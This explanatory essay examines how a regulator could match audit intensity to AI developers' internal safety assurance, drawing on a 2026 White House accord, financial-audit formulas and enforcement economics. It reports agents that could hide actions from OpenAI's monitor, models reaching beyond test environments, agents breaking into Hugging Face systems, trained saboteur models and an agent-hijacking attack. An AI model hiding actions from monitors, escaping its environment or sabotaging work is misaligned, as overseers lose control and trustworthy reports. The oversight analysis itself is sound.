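# How a regulator should match audit intensity to an AI developer's own safety assurance

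## What does it mean to match audits to a company's own safety checks?

In aviation, banking, nuclear power and other fields, regulators decide how closely to examine a company partly by judging how well it examines itself. A company with strong internal checks may get fewer or shorter visits, which frees the regulator's staff to examine companies with weaker ones. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). With the accord, frontier AI developers, which build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, accepted the outline of such an arrangement.

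The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of the accord, whose signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits. The first layer is the company's internal controls, which monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from both the internal and external checkers. The hacking clause was a response to recent disclosures by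 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, noted by Infosecurity Magazine, that models had reached beyond their test environments.

None of this is law. Trump called the accord morally binding and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), described the approach as "self-policing". It carries no penalties, and no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance, as the National Law Review explained. The signatories wrote, however, that codifying the steps in law may eventually make sense.

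At first the accord had no dates either. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed the timetable reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for its board committee to meet and review compliance. The order is slightly odd, since the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would presumably test against.

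A company can meet every one of these deadlines by having a team, a contract, a roadmap or a scheduled meeting in place. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't name a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories left open how often the auditor returns, how thoroughly it investigates, and whether a company with an excellent internal team should get a lighter audit than one with a token team. A regulator who turned the accord into binding rules would have to settle all of these questions, with a limited number of people to send.

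### Whose work, and whose word

Internal assurance is the work a company does to check that its own safety controls exist and function. It includes testing, internal audit and review by the board. In the accord's scheme, the internal team and the board committee provide this assurance, and the controls are mostly what they check.

A self-assessment is the company's own stated conclusion about its risks and controls, given to a regulator or the public. Its quality can easily differ from that of the company's internal assurance, because a company can test thoroughly and then publish an overly optimistic summary, or publish a careful, candid document after little testing. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is a self-assessment, and the experiments behind the report are internal assurance.

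An external audit is an examination by people independent of the company, whether they work for a regulator or a third party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit more narrowly, as work by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The third party verifies specific claims, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, a team that tested only the public version of a product would be doing an assessment, not an audit. The broader definition is better suited to the question of audit intensity, because the amount of access is one of the things a regulator can choose.

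Reliance means using the company's own work instead of checking the same thing independently. An outside auditor can rely on the company fully, by accepting its test results as they stand, or more cautiously, by first reproducing a sample of its internal evaluations to confirm that they ran as described. Reproducing a sample gives the auditor some grounds for using the rest, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for the more demanding of their four proposed levels of assurance. A regulator that checks a company less because the company checks itself well is also relying on the company. Financial auditors have a formula for this trade-off.

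### The product, the controls and the checking

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI tied the work to its commitments under the accord. These agreements and a few earlier exercises show that "auditing an AI company" can refer to very different jobs.

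One job of an audit is to check the product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such check. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for users, and found two new security vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan that is also mostly a check of the product. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, testing whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the mechanisms that control them. They will also ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt, which is partly a question about the company's controls.

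Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, directly examined the internal system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a plan for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, to spend six weeks reviewing the evaluations that OpenAI runs on its own models after training. Transluce will assess how well those evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

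The findings from some of these jobs apply more widely than others. A clean result on a product applies only to that version, while a clean result on a monitoring system applies to every model that runs under it, as long as the system stays the same. A good finding about the company's own evaluations is relevant even to models the company hasn't built yet, so it is the most natural reason to send fewer auditors next year. It is also the most indirect evidence of safety, because even excellent evaluations achieve nothing if managers release the model regardless of the results.

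The accord is vague about what its external auditor does. In the September text, the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection work. In the White House's December statement, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds closer to checking the product. Neither version clearly has the auditor examine the internal team's work.

### Inspectors and hired auditors

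In an inspection, the regulator's own staff examine the company. In a third-party audit, a private organisation examines it and the regulator relies on the results. CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent fall somewhere between the two, because government staff did the work but under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues favour having private organisations do most of the auditing while governments oversee them. They argue that governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise and to move at the industry's pace, and that letting them both make the rules and do the audits would concentrate power over AI. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit auditors, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Under the accord, though, the company hires its own auditor. According to the National Law Review, such an auditor could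 still perform a meaningful review, but its credibility would depend on the safeguards around its independence and the scope of its work.

A regulator also may not see the full audit. OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator who wanted to rely on either audit would need a legal right to the full version, because otherwise it would see only what the public sees.

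Reliance on a company's own checks can also build up unnoticed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes. Anyone who reads their findings and assumes the vulnerabilities are fixed is relying on OpenAI's self-assessment, even though the findings came from outsiders.

### Five dials

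Audit intensity is how much outside checking a company gets. It has at least five aspects, and a regulator can adjust each one separately.

Frequency is how often the auditors come. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on a review of whole companies, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of following public releases. An audit tied to releases could miss a model that the company used internally for months before selling it.

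Depth is how far the auditors pursue each thing they examine. For example, CAISI's team found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. After further analysis, the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. A shallower audit with the same access would have reported the two flaws as harmless.

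Breadth is how much of the company the auditors cover. Transluce will see a handful of models and a selection of evaluations. Brundage and colleagues warn about "portfolio blindness", in which auditors find a flagship product well controlled but never see a riskier internal model or a variant built for one customer. Their favourable finding is accurate for the flagship product but misleads anyone who applies it to the whole company.

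Access is what the auditors may see and whom they may talk to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November terms gave them less. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's staff, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good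 Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, given that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit any, but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

Notice is how much warning the company gets before an audit. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and three outside researchers investigated. They had two days on site at first, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in all. An unannounced visit would be the opposite extreme. Transluce cannot make one because OpenAI reviews Transluce's staff before they arrive.

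A low setting on one dial also limits what the others can achieve. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material and so few days that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. More access would not have helped them much without more time.

### Two opposite errors

A regulator setting audit intensity can waste scarce auditors on a company whose own checks already find the same problems. These audits take a lot of skilled labor. Apollo's pilot comes to 24 person-months if its six evaluators work full time, and it covers one company and one family of risks. Repeating it at all six signatories would take 144 person-months, or twelve years of one person's work. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring.

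The opposite error is to trust a company whose assurance exists only on paper. Such a company has an assurance team, a contract with an auditor and a board committee, but the team lacks the skill or standing to stop anything. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case of excessive self-certification and deference, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. They also argue that a single audit standard for every purpose would be either too weak where audits matter most or needlessly burdensome where a lighter audit would do. They were writing about different uses of audits, but the point also applies to companies whose assurance differs in quality.

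With a fixed staff, over-auditing sound companies makes misplaced trust in others more likely, because every week an auditor spends on a sound company is a week away from one with a hollow safety programme. Unnecessary audits are also easier to see, since they use up the regulator's budget and draw complaints from the company, while misplaced trust may have no visible effect for years, until something fails. That gives a regulator under pressure a reason to drift towards trust. On paper, sound and hollow programmes look much alike, and both come with favourable self-assessments. Telling them apart takes outside checking, so even a regulator who means to go easy on sound companies has to spend some audit time on them first.

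## Why should good internal checks earn lighter outside checks?

Financial auditors routinely do less testing at a client whose own controls work well. They justify this with a short probability argument, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has built into its standards for auditors of US listed companies. Under its *AS 1101* (2010), the auditor tries to limit "audit risk", the chance of approving accounts that contain a serious error. For a safety regulator, the equivalent is the chance that a serious fault exists and nobody inside or outside the company finds it.

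### The auditor's formula

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious fault before anyone applies a control. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss a fault that exists. Detection risk is the chance that the outside auditor misses a fault that the controls also missed. Multiplied together, they give the audit risk:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

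The auditor sets a tolerable level of audit risk, estimates inherent risk and control risk, and works out how much detection risk that leaves. Suppose the tolerable audit risk is 5% and inherent risk is 80%. Out of 100 such companies, 80 would have a serious fault if they had no controls. If the controls miss 20% of faults, 16 companies still have one, and the auditor can miss 5 of those 16, or about 31%, and still meet the target. If the controls miss 60%, 48 companies still have a fault, and the auditor can miss only about 10% of them.

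These percentages determine how many records the auditor must check. Suppose 5% of the safety-test records at a faulty company are bad, and finding one bad record is enough to reveal the problem. The chance that a sample of n records contains no bad ones is 0.95 to the power n. The auditor must sample 23 records to bring that chance below 31%, and 45 to bring it down to 10%.

| Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Sample if 5% of items are faulty | Sample if 0.1% are faulty |
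|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 23 | 1,163 |
| 60% | 10% | 45 | 2,261 |
| 100% (no reliance) | 6% | 55 | 2,772 |

Good controls roughly halve the outside work in both columns, but the number of items saved is far larger when faults are rare.

Before examining fewer records, the auditor needs evidence that the company's controls work. PCAOB's *AS 2301* (2010) requires auditors to assume the maximum control risk unless they have evidence for a lower figure, and asking the company's staff is not enough. Auditors must also test the control directly, even if their own tests of the accounts found no errors. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, if an auditor will tolerate a control that fails 5% of the time, a sample of 60 cases with no failures is reassuring, while two failures may be too many. In the example with 5% faulty items, the auditor would then examine 60 cases of the control at work to avoid examining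 32 records. That isn't worthwhile unless the control cases take much less work to examine or the same control protects many products. With 0.1% faulty items, the same test could spare the auditor about 1,600 records.

Taken literally, the formula would also excuse some companies from outside checks. With 80% inherent risk and a 5% target, a company whose controls missed only 6% of faults would already meet the target without an audit. But the PCAOB requires auditors to do at least some testing of their own on every significant account, whatever they think of the controls.

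The formula is less reliable for AI systems. PCAOB warns that it leaves out some factors, and the version in the standard assumes that an auditor who looks at a faulty item will almost always recognise the fault. But CAISI's testers at first dismissed the two real vulnerabilities they found in ChatGPT Agent. Inherent risk is even harder to quantify. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm. A regulator facing such uncertainty can still conclude that better controls justify a smaller sample, but it shouldn't rely heavily on the figure of 23.

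### What the company does in response

The formula also treats control risk as a fixed property of the company, but managers decide how much to spend on controls and may change that amount once auditors come less often.

Economists usually model this choice with an idea from Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. In the simple version in Heyes's *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000), a firm complies if complying costs no more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. If inspections sometimes miss violations, the fine is multiplied instead by the chance of getting caught, which is lower.

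Suppose a developer could save $10 million a year by cutting back its internal testing, but would face a $50 million penalty if the regulator found out. With a 30% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $15 million, so the developer keeps testing. If the regulator then halves its checks because the testing is good, the chance of getting caught falls to 15% and the expected penalty to $7.5 million. The developer would now save money by cutting back the testing that earned it the lighter checks.

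The regulator could double the penalty to compensate, but statutes often cap fines, a severe penalty that regulators rarely use can look capricious, and a firm can't pay more than it owns. The White House accord has no legal penalty, so the expected penalty is zero however often the auditors visit, and only motives such as reputation remain.

The kind of checking the regulator reduces also matters. Heyes describes an earlier model of his in which firms can spend money to make violations harder to find, for example by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to sample the dirty one. In that model, more frequent inspections encourage firms to hide violations, while more thorough inspections encourage them to be more transparent. If this holds for AI developers, a regulator short of staff should make inspections less frequent before it makes them less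 thorough.

It can also make the remaining checks hard to predict. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their timing and locations, test some items that seem unimportant, and do some work unannounced. The rule for choosing targets doesn't have to be secret. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor who commits to a known set of probabilities and an opponent who responds as well as it can. The opponent may know that the auditor will examine a given target one time in five, but it doesn't know which time.

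### Two groups of firms

In "Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted" (1988), the economist Winston Harrington suggested another way to get more out of few inspections. He started from a puzzle in American pollution control. Connecticut recorded 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221, according to figures that Heyes quotes from Harrington. Yet most firms complied most of the time.

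In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the good group, and it moves any firm it catches violating the rules into a bad group, which faces more inspections and larger fines. A firm in the bad group can return to the good group if an inspector finds it complying.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) sets a firm's cost of complying at 200 per period. In the good group, the chance of an inspection is 20% and the fine is 50. In the bad group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300, and a firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of moving to the good group.

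A firm in the bad group that considered only the current period would cheat, because the expected fine is 150 and complying costs 200. But complying also gives it a 45% chance of moving to the good group, where cheating costs an average of 10 per period in fines. If there is always a 90% chance that the game continues for another period, a firm that cheats forever in the bad group can expect to pay 1,500 in total, compared with about 877 for one that complies until its release and cheats only in the good group. The firm therefore complies while it is in the bad group. Over the long run it complies about 31% of the time, and the regulator inspects it in about 29% of periods. Inspecting the same firm in half of all periods, with a fine of 300 every time it was caught, would produce no compliance.

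In this version of the model, lightly inspected firms are mostly those getting away with violations, which is awkward for anyone who wants to reward good companies. The firm cheats whenever it is in the good group. Demotion doesn't deter it much, because its best response would be to comply, which costs the same 200 in either group. Only firms with compliance costs below the expected fine of 10 comply in both groups.

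To keep a company in the good group honest, demotion has to impose a loss beyond the cost of complying. Suppose a spell in the bad group also costs the firm 1,000 in delays, disruption and lost customers. The expected loss from cheating in the good group is then 20% of 1,050, or 210, which is more than the 200 it saves. The firm now complies, although the fine is still small and the chance of inspection is still one in five. A frontier AI developer might face a similar loss if demotion meant waiting for an outside review before each release.

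Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme (without the extra cost) on 114 students playing for money, and the students' behavior roughly matched the model. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of release, they violated 89% of the time in the good group and 37% in the bad one. When the chance of release was only 10%, violations in the bad group rose to 49%. Companies may well behave differently from undergraduates, but the result suggests that a strict regime deters fewer violations when those in it have little chance of getting out.

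Enforcement of the US Clean Air Act provides evidence from real firms. Regulators classify some plants as priority violators, and *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) found that these plants received an average of 1.12 inspections per quarter, against 0.2 for compliant plants. After a federal review in 2012, Florida substantially raised its penalties for priority violators and changed little for everyone else. Compliance improved among all of the state's plants, including those outside the priority group, and emissions of harmful pollutants fell by roughly 31%, compared with similar plants in other states. Fear of being moved into the priority group would explain these results, although Blundell doesn't rule out other explanations.

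Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that priority status is itself costly to most plants, so the additional cost in the example above is plausible. According to their model, ending this escalating treatment while holding fines constant would raise pollution damage by 164%.

Many US agencies treat frequent violators more harshly, but Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that keeping a threat against those firms credible costs the regulator more. In theory, a harsher design that adds a third group, which habitual offenders can never leave, can greatly reduce violations. But Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in that group. The regulator is then back to inspecting everyone. Because the accord has only six signatories and methods for testing AI systems are immature,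 permanent demotion looks like a bad idea.

### Responding to more than the record

So far we have assumed that firms comply only as much as penalties force them to. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics explain surprisingly high compliance by social norms and corporate culture. If that is even partly right, heavy checking can do harm as well as waste time. Heyes cites the economist Bruno Frey's idea of "motivational crowding-out", in which people become less willing to do something voluntarily as others try harder to force them.

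*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out a strategy for regulators who face both willing and unwilling firms. The regulator begins with persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up a pyramid of responses, from warnings and fines to the loss of the firm's licence, and it moves back down when the firm starts to cooperate. A company with strong internal assurance would normally deal with the regulator at the bottom of the pyramid, knowing that it could eventually lose its licence if it stopped cooperating.

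This works best when a firm's main problem is its attitude. A fully cooperative developer could still have poor tests because its staff misunderstand how their models fail. Baldwin and Black (2008) argue in *Really responsive regulation* that, besides a firm's attitude, regulators should consider how the firm operates and thinks, the institutions around it, how well the regulatory regime performs, how different regulatory tools work, and changes in any of these.

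The same two scholars then applied this to risk-based regulation, in which a regulator scores firms and sends its staff to those with the highest scores. *Really Responsive Risk‐Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes an ideal form in which the regulator assesses how likely a firm is to break the rules and how much that would damage the regulator's objectives, and sets its priorities by a transparent and defensible system. Black and Baldwin want a more nuanced version because regulators have to detect problems, develop responses, enforce them, assess the results and modify the approach, and each task has its own difficulties.

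Scoring companies by their internal assurance could go most wrong in detection and assessment. A company with a good score gets few visits, so the regulator collects little new evidence about whether the score is right. If the company deteriorates, it could keep its good score for years because nobody checked. Visiting some highly rated companies is therefore worthwhile as a test of the rating system, even when the regulator expects to find nothing wrong.

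### Substitutes or complements

The case for lighter outside checks depends on internal and external checks being substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other. The PCAOB describes the risks in its formula as "independent". But the two kinds of checks could also be complements, since a company may have good internal assurance largely because outsiders keep checking it.

This could happen in several ways even without fines. An internal safety team that wants to delay a release has a stronger argument if it can tell managers that an auditor will find the problem anyway. Outsiders can also show a company its blind spots, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's monitoring system. And some internal assurance exists only because outsiders asked for it. The accord's signatories are to have their internal teams in place by a date they agreed with the White House.

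Suppose, as in the earlier figures, that a company's controls miss 20% of faults and auditors examine 45 records. The audit risk is then about 1.6%, well below the 5% target, so the regulator reasonably cuts the sample to 23 records and expects the risk to rise to 5%. If the company responds by neglecting its controls until they miss 60% of faults, the risk rises to about 15%. The risk would be the same if the company had been overrated from the start and its controls had always missed 60% of faults.

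Proposals for regulating AI developers don't always treat internal assurance and outside oversight as substitutes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles and leave developers considerable freedom over how to meet them, because developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. It also recommends that regulators and third parties oversee developers closely, because developers' incentives don't match the public interest. So a regulator can defer to a company's expertise without inspecting it less. The paper doesn't show that internal assurance would weaken if inspections stopped, but its assumption about incentives gives a reason to expect some weakening.

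Both views are probably right about some of a company's checks. A developer loses customers if its coding product keeps crashing, so it would test for crashes even without a regulator. It has a weaker commercial reason to look hard for flaws in how it monitors models that it uses only internally, because no customer will notice those flaws and much of the harm could fall on other people. Lighter outside checking is therefore easier to defend for crash testing than for internal monitoring, even if the same internal team does excellent work on both.

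## How can a regulator judge the quality of internal assurance?

Someone has to judge the quality of a company's internal checks before those checks can justify lighter outside ones. Financial auditors make this judgment whenever a client has internal auditors, and they have had written criteria for it since at least the early 1990s.

The IAASB, which writes auditing standards used around the world, sets out criteria in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). An outside auditor may use internal auditors' work only if they are objective, competent, and systematic and disciplined in their approach. Under the American equivalent, the PCAOB's AS 2605, the auditor assesses competence and objectivity, and written procedures and good records count towards competence.

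The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA (2026), complained to the PCAOB that AS 2605 has barely changed since 2003. The IIA wants outside auditors to judge internal auditors against its standards and treat IIA certificates as evidence of competence. The IIA would benefit from these changes, and a certificate in auditing wouldn't show that its holder knows how a language model can cheat on a test.

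### The accountants' criteria in an AI company

Objectivity depends largely on who the internal auditors answer to. The IAASB asks whether they have direct access to the board, whether the board oversees their hiring and pay, and whether anyone restricts what they may tell the outside auditor. PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, the older text behind AS 2605, also calls for checking whether rules stop people from auditing an area where they recently worked or will soon work. By these criteria, an AI safety team whose head reports to the executive in charge of the launch is in a weak position, and would be in a stronger one if the head reported to a board committee that also set the head's pay.

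Many members of an AI company's safety team build or run its safeguards, such as by writing filters, running the monitoring or training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Under ISA 610, people with operational duties like these ordinarily can't count as internal auditors. Their checks are controls, which someone else has to test. A company with a hundred safety researchers might therefore have only two internal auditors.

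A regulator can't tell from an organisation chart whether managers listen to the safety team, but it could ask whether the team has ever delayed a release. A delay is good evidence that they do, although one delay to a minor product proves little. The absence of delays is harder to interpret, because there may have been no release that deserved one. A record of every objection the team raised over the past two years, and what management did about each, would help. If the team objected nine times and was overruled every time, it has no real power. Having no objections on record may mean that the team lacks the skill or the nerve to raise them.

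To be competent, an AI company's assurance team needs people who understand how models fail and how attackers exploit them, people who know how to run an audit, and enough time and computing power to test properly before each release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that frontier AI developers have deep technical expertise but may have to build up their knowledge of internal auditing. A regulator impressed by the technical staff could easily overlook a lack of auditing skill.

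A systematic team plans, supervises, reviews and documents its work consistently. For AI evaluations, that would mean writing down the test and the pass mark before seeing results, keeping records of failed and abandoned runs, and having a second person check the scoring. Otherwise even honest experts can keep adjusting a test until it gives a reassuring result.

The IAASB states that strong objectivity cannot compensate for a lack of competence, or the reverse. A regulator that scores these qualities should therefore rely on the lowest score rather than the average. A team with nine out of ten for competence, nine for discipline and two for objectivity would average almost seven, but the regulator could place little trust in its reports whenever a launch was at stake.

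ISA 610 also requires outside auditors to do more of the work themselves where the risk is higher or the work involves more judgement. For an AI regulator, checking that a company switched on its logging takes little judgement, but deciding whether a model gives meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon takes a great deal, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Even excellent internal assurance would therefore save the regulator less work on dangerous capabilities than on routine controls.

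The IAASB requires auditors to repeat some internal work even when they are allowed to rely on it. American bank supervisors have moved in the other direction. Under the Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), examiners should not repeat a bank's own check that it has fixed a problem if they consider its internal audit sound. According to the Federal Reserve OIG (2026), the central bank's inspector general, supervisors will give priority to checking fixes at banks whose internal audit lacks a satisfactory rating. This sends examiners to the banks where they are most likely to find problems, but it also removes one way they could discover that a satisfactory rating was wrong. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could accept OpenAI's assurance that it had patched the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found, as long as OpenAI's internal audit had a good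 rating. The IAASB's rule seems safer to copy, because nobody has much experience rating internal audit teams at AI companies.

### Documents, interviews and decision records

Documents are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. A company with no written test plan has already failed, but having the right documents does little to show that a company's assurance is good. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

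Interviews get closer to what people actually do, and employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management. But Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that staff may censor themselves because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or stand to gain financially from a release. Reading staff messages has a similar drawback, because employees who expect it may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

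Records made at the time of a decision are usually more reliable than later memories, because the people writing them didn't know which decisions a regulator would ask about. An auditor could pick a past release and trace it through the records from the first test result to the final approval. This could show, for example, that the developer approved the release two days before the biosecurity tests finished, which the auditor couldn't learn from a policy document.

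### Repeating a sample of the company's tests

A regulator can also rerun some of the company's tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, reports that this often reveals subtle problems, such as errors in how the company implemented a test or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

Suppose that an unknown share p of a company's test results would come out differently if an outsider repeated them properly. If the auditor picks n results at random, the chance that all of them match is (1 − p) to the power n. To find the highest value of p that a clean sample leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

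(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. With 30 clean results, the upper bound on the share of wrong results is about 3/30, or 10%. If more than 10% of the company's results were wrong, a random sample of 30 would be clean less than 5% of the time. But even after 30 successful repetitions, a company with 1,000 results on file could still have 90 wrong ones.

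| Results repeated | Upper bound if all match | Upper bound if one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

The second row matches the PCAOB's sample of 60 control cases.

This inference fails if the company chooses the sample. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 results are wrong and the company has a fair idea which ones. It can offer 30 correct ones, and the auditor will find no discrepancies. The auditor then knows for certain only that at least 30 of the 1,000 results are right. To prevent this, the company should hand over a complete list of its tests, including abandoned runs, before the auditor draws the sample. It also shouldn't have time to redo the chosen tests before the auditor sees the original records.

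An auditor's choice of which results to check can also invalidate the inference. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This is a sensible way to find important errors, but the 3/n bound applies only to a random sample. To find those errors and still use the bound, an auditor should draw a random sample first, then add the worrying cases and keep the two sets of results separate.

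AI models don't always give the same answer twice, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as a discrepancy. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to dismiss each mismatch as chance. The 30 results also need to be reasonably independent. If they all came from the same scoring program, they would be closer to one observation than to 30, since a single bug could affect them all.

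Most importantly, repeating a test only shows whether the company ran it correctly. If the test can't detect deception, an outsider who repeats it perfectly won't detect it either. ISA 610 partly addresses this by letting external auditors examine similar items that the internal auditors didn't. Someone auditing an AI developer could write new prompts for the same danger and check whether the model still behaves well, which would help expose a company that had tuned its model to the old prompts.

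### Planting known faults

The most direct way to test whether internal checks catch faults is to plant some. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, applied the idea to a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

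On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged individual conversations in which the other two misbehaved, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading some of the highest-scoring conversations himself. The researchers believe the agent would have succeeded by itself if the harmless models in the experiment, which behaved unusually badly, had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models. Still, a regulator normally receives a summary, and this one would have missed two of the saboteurs.

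A team that catches only 37% of such faults would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a control risk as high as 63%, even if we treat the three saboteurs as a random sample of possible faults. The team would have to catch 14 out of 14 planted faults to support a control risk of 20%, the figure for good controls in the earlier audit example.

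The test was also easy in some ways, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour and Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage. An internal team might be less alert during ordinary work. A regulator could make the test more realistic by having an outsider plant the faults without telling the team when. Some faults wouldn't require training a new model. For example, the outsider could alter a few test results before they reach the reviewers, or disable a monitoring rule in a copy of the system that serves no customers. But planted faults only measure how well a team finds the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

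Planting faults is expensive and needs a lot of cooperation from the company, so a regulator would probably reserve it for the controls it intends to rely on most. For those controls, it is hard to see what else could justify a low estimate of control risk, because documents, interviews and repeated tests can all look excellent even when the company's tests cannot detect the fault that matters.

### Proposals for AI companies

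Gomez and colleagues consider how an AI company could set up an internal audit team, as accountants use the term. They distinguish audits of the model, audits of the systems around it (such as security and monitoring), and audits of governance (who makes decisions and who can stop a release). Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but their findings go out of date fastest, and they can't protect a company against theft of the model. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last longer, but a company can do well in one even if its technical controls don't work.

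The paper favours a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, while the specialists add credibility and skills. The paper treats yearly audits as the normal minimum, with more frequent audits for the highest-risk areas or after serious incidents, rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and continuous automated checks where possible. It also insists that auditors who can't see technical information should claim only limited assurance. These are reasoned judgements drawn mostly from other industries' practice. The paper doesn't test whether companies with this kind of audit team have fewer safety failures.

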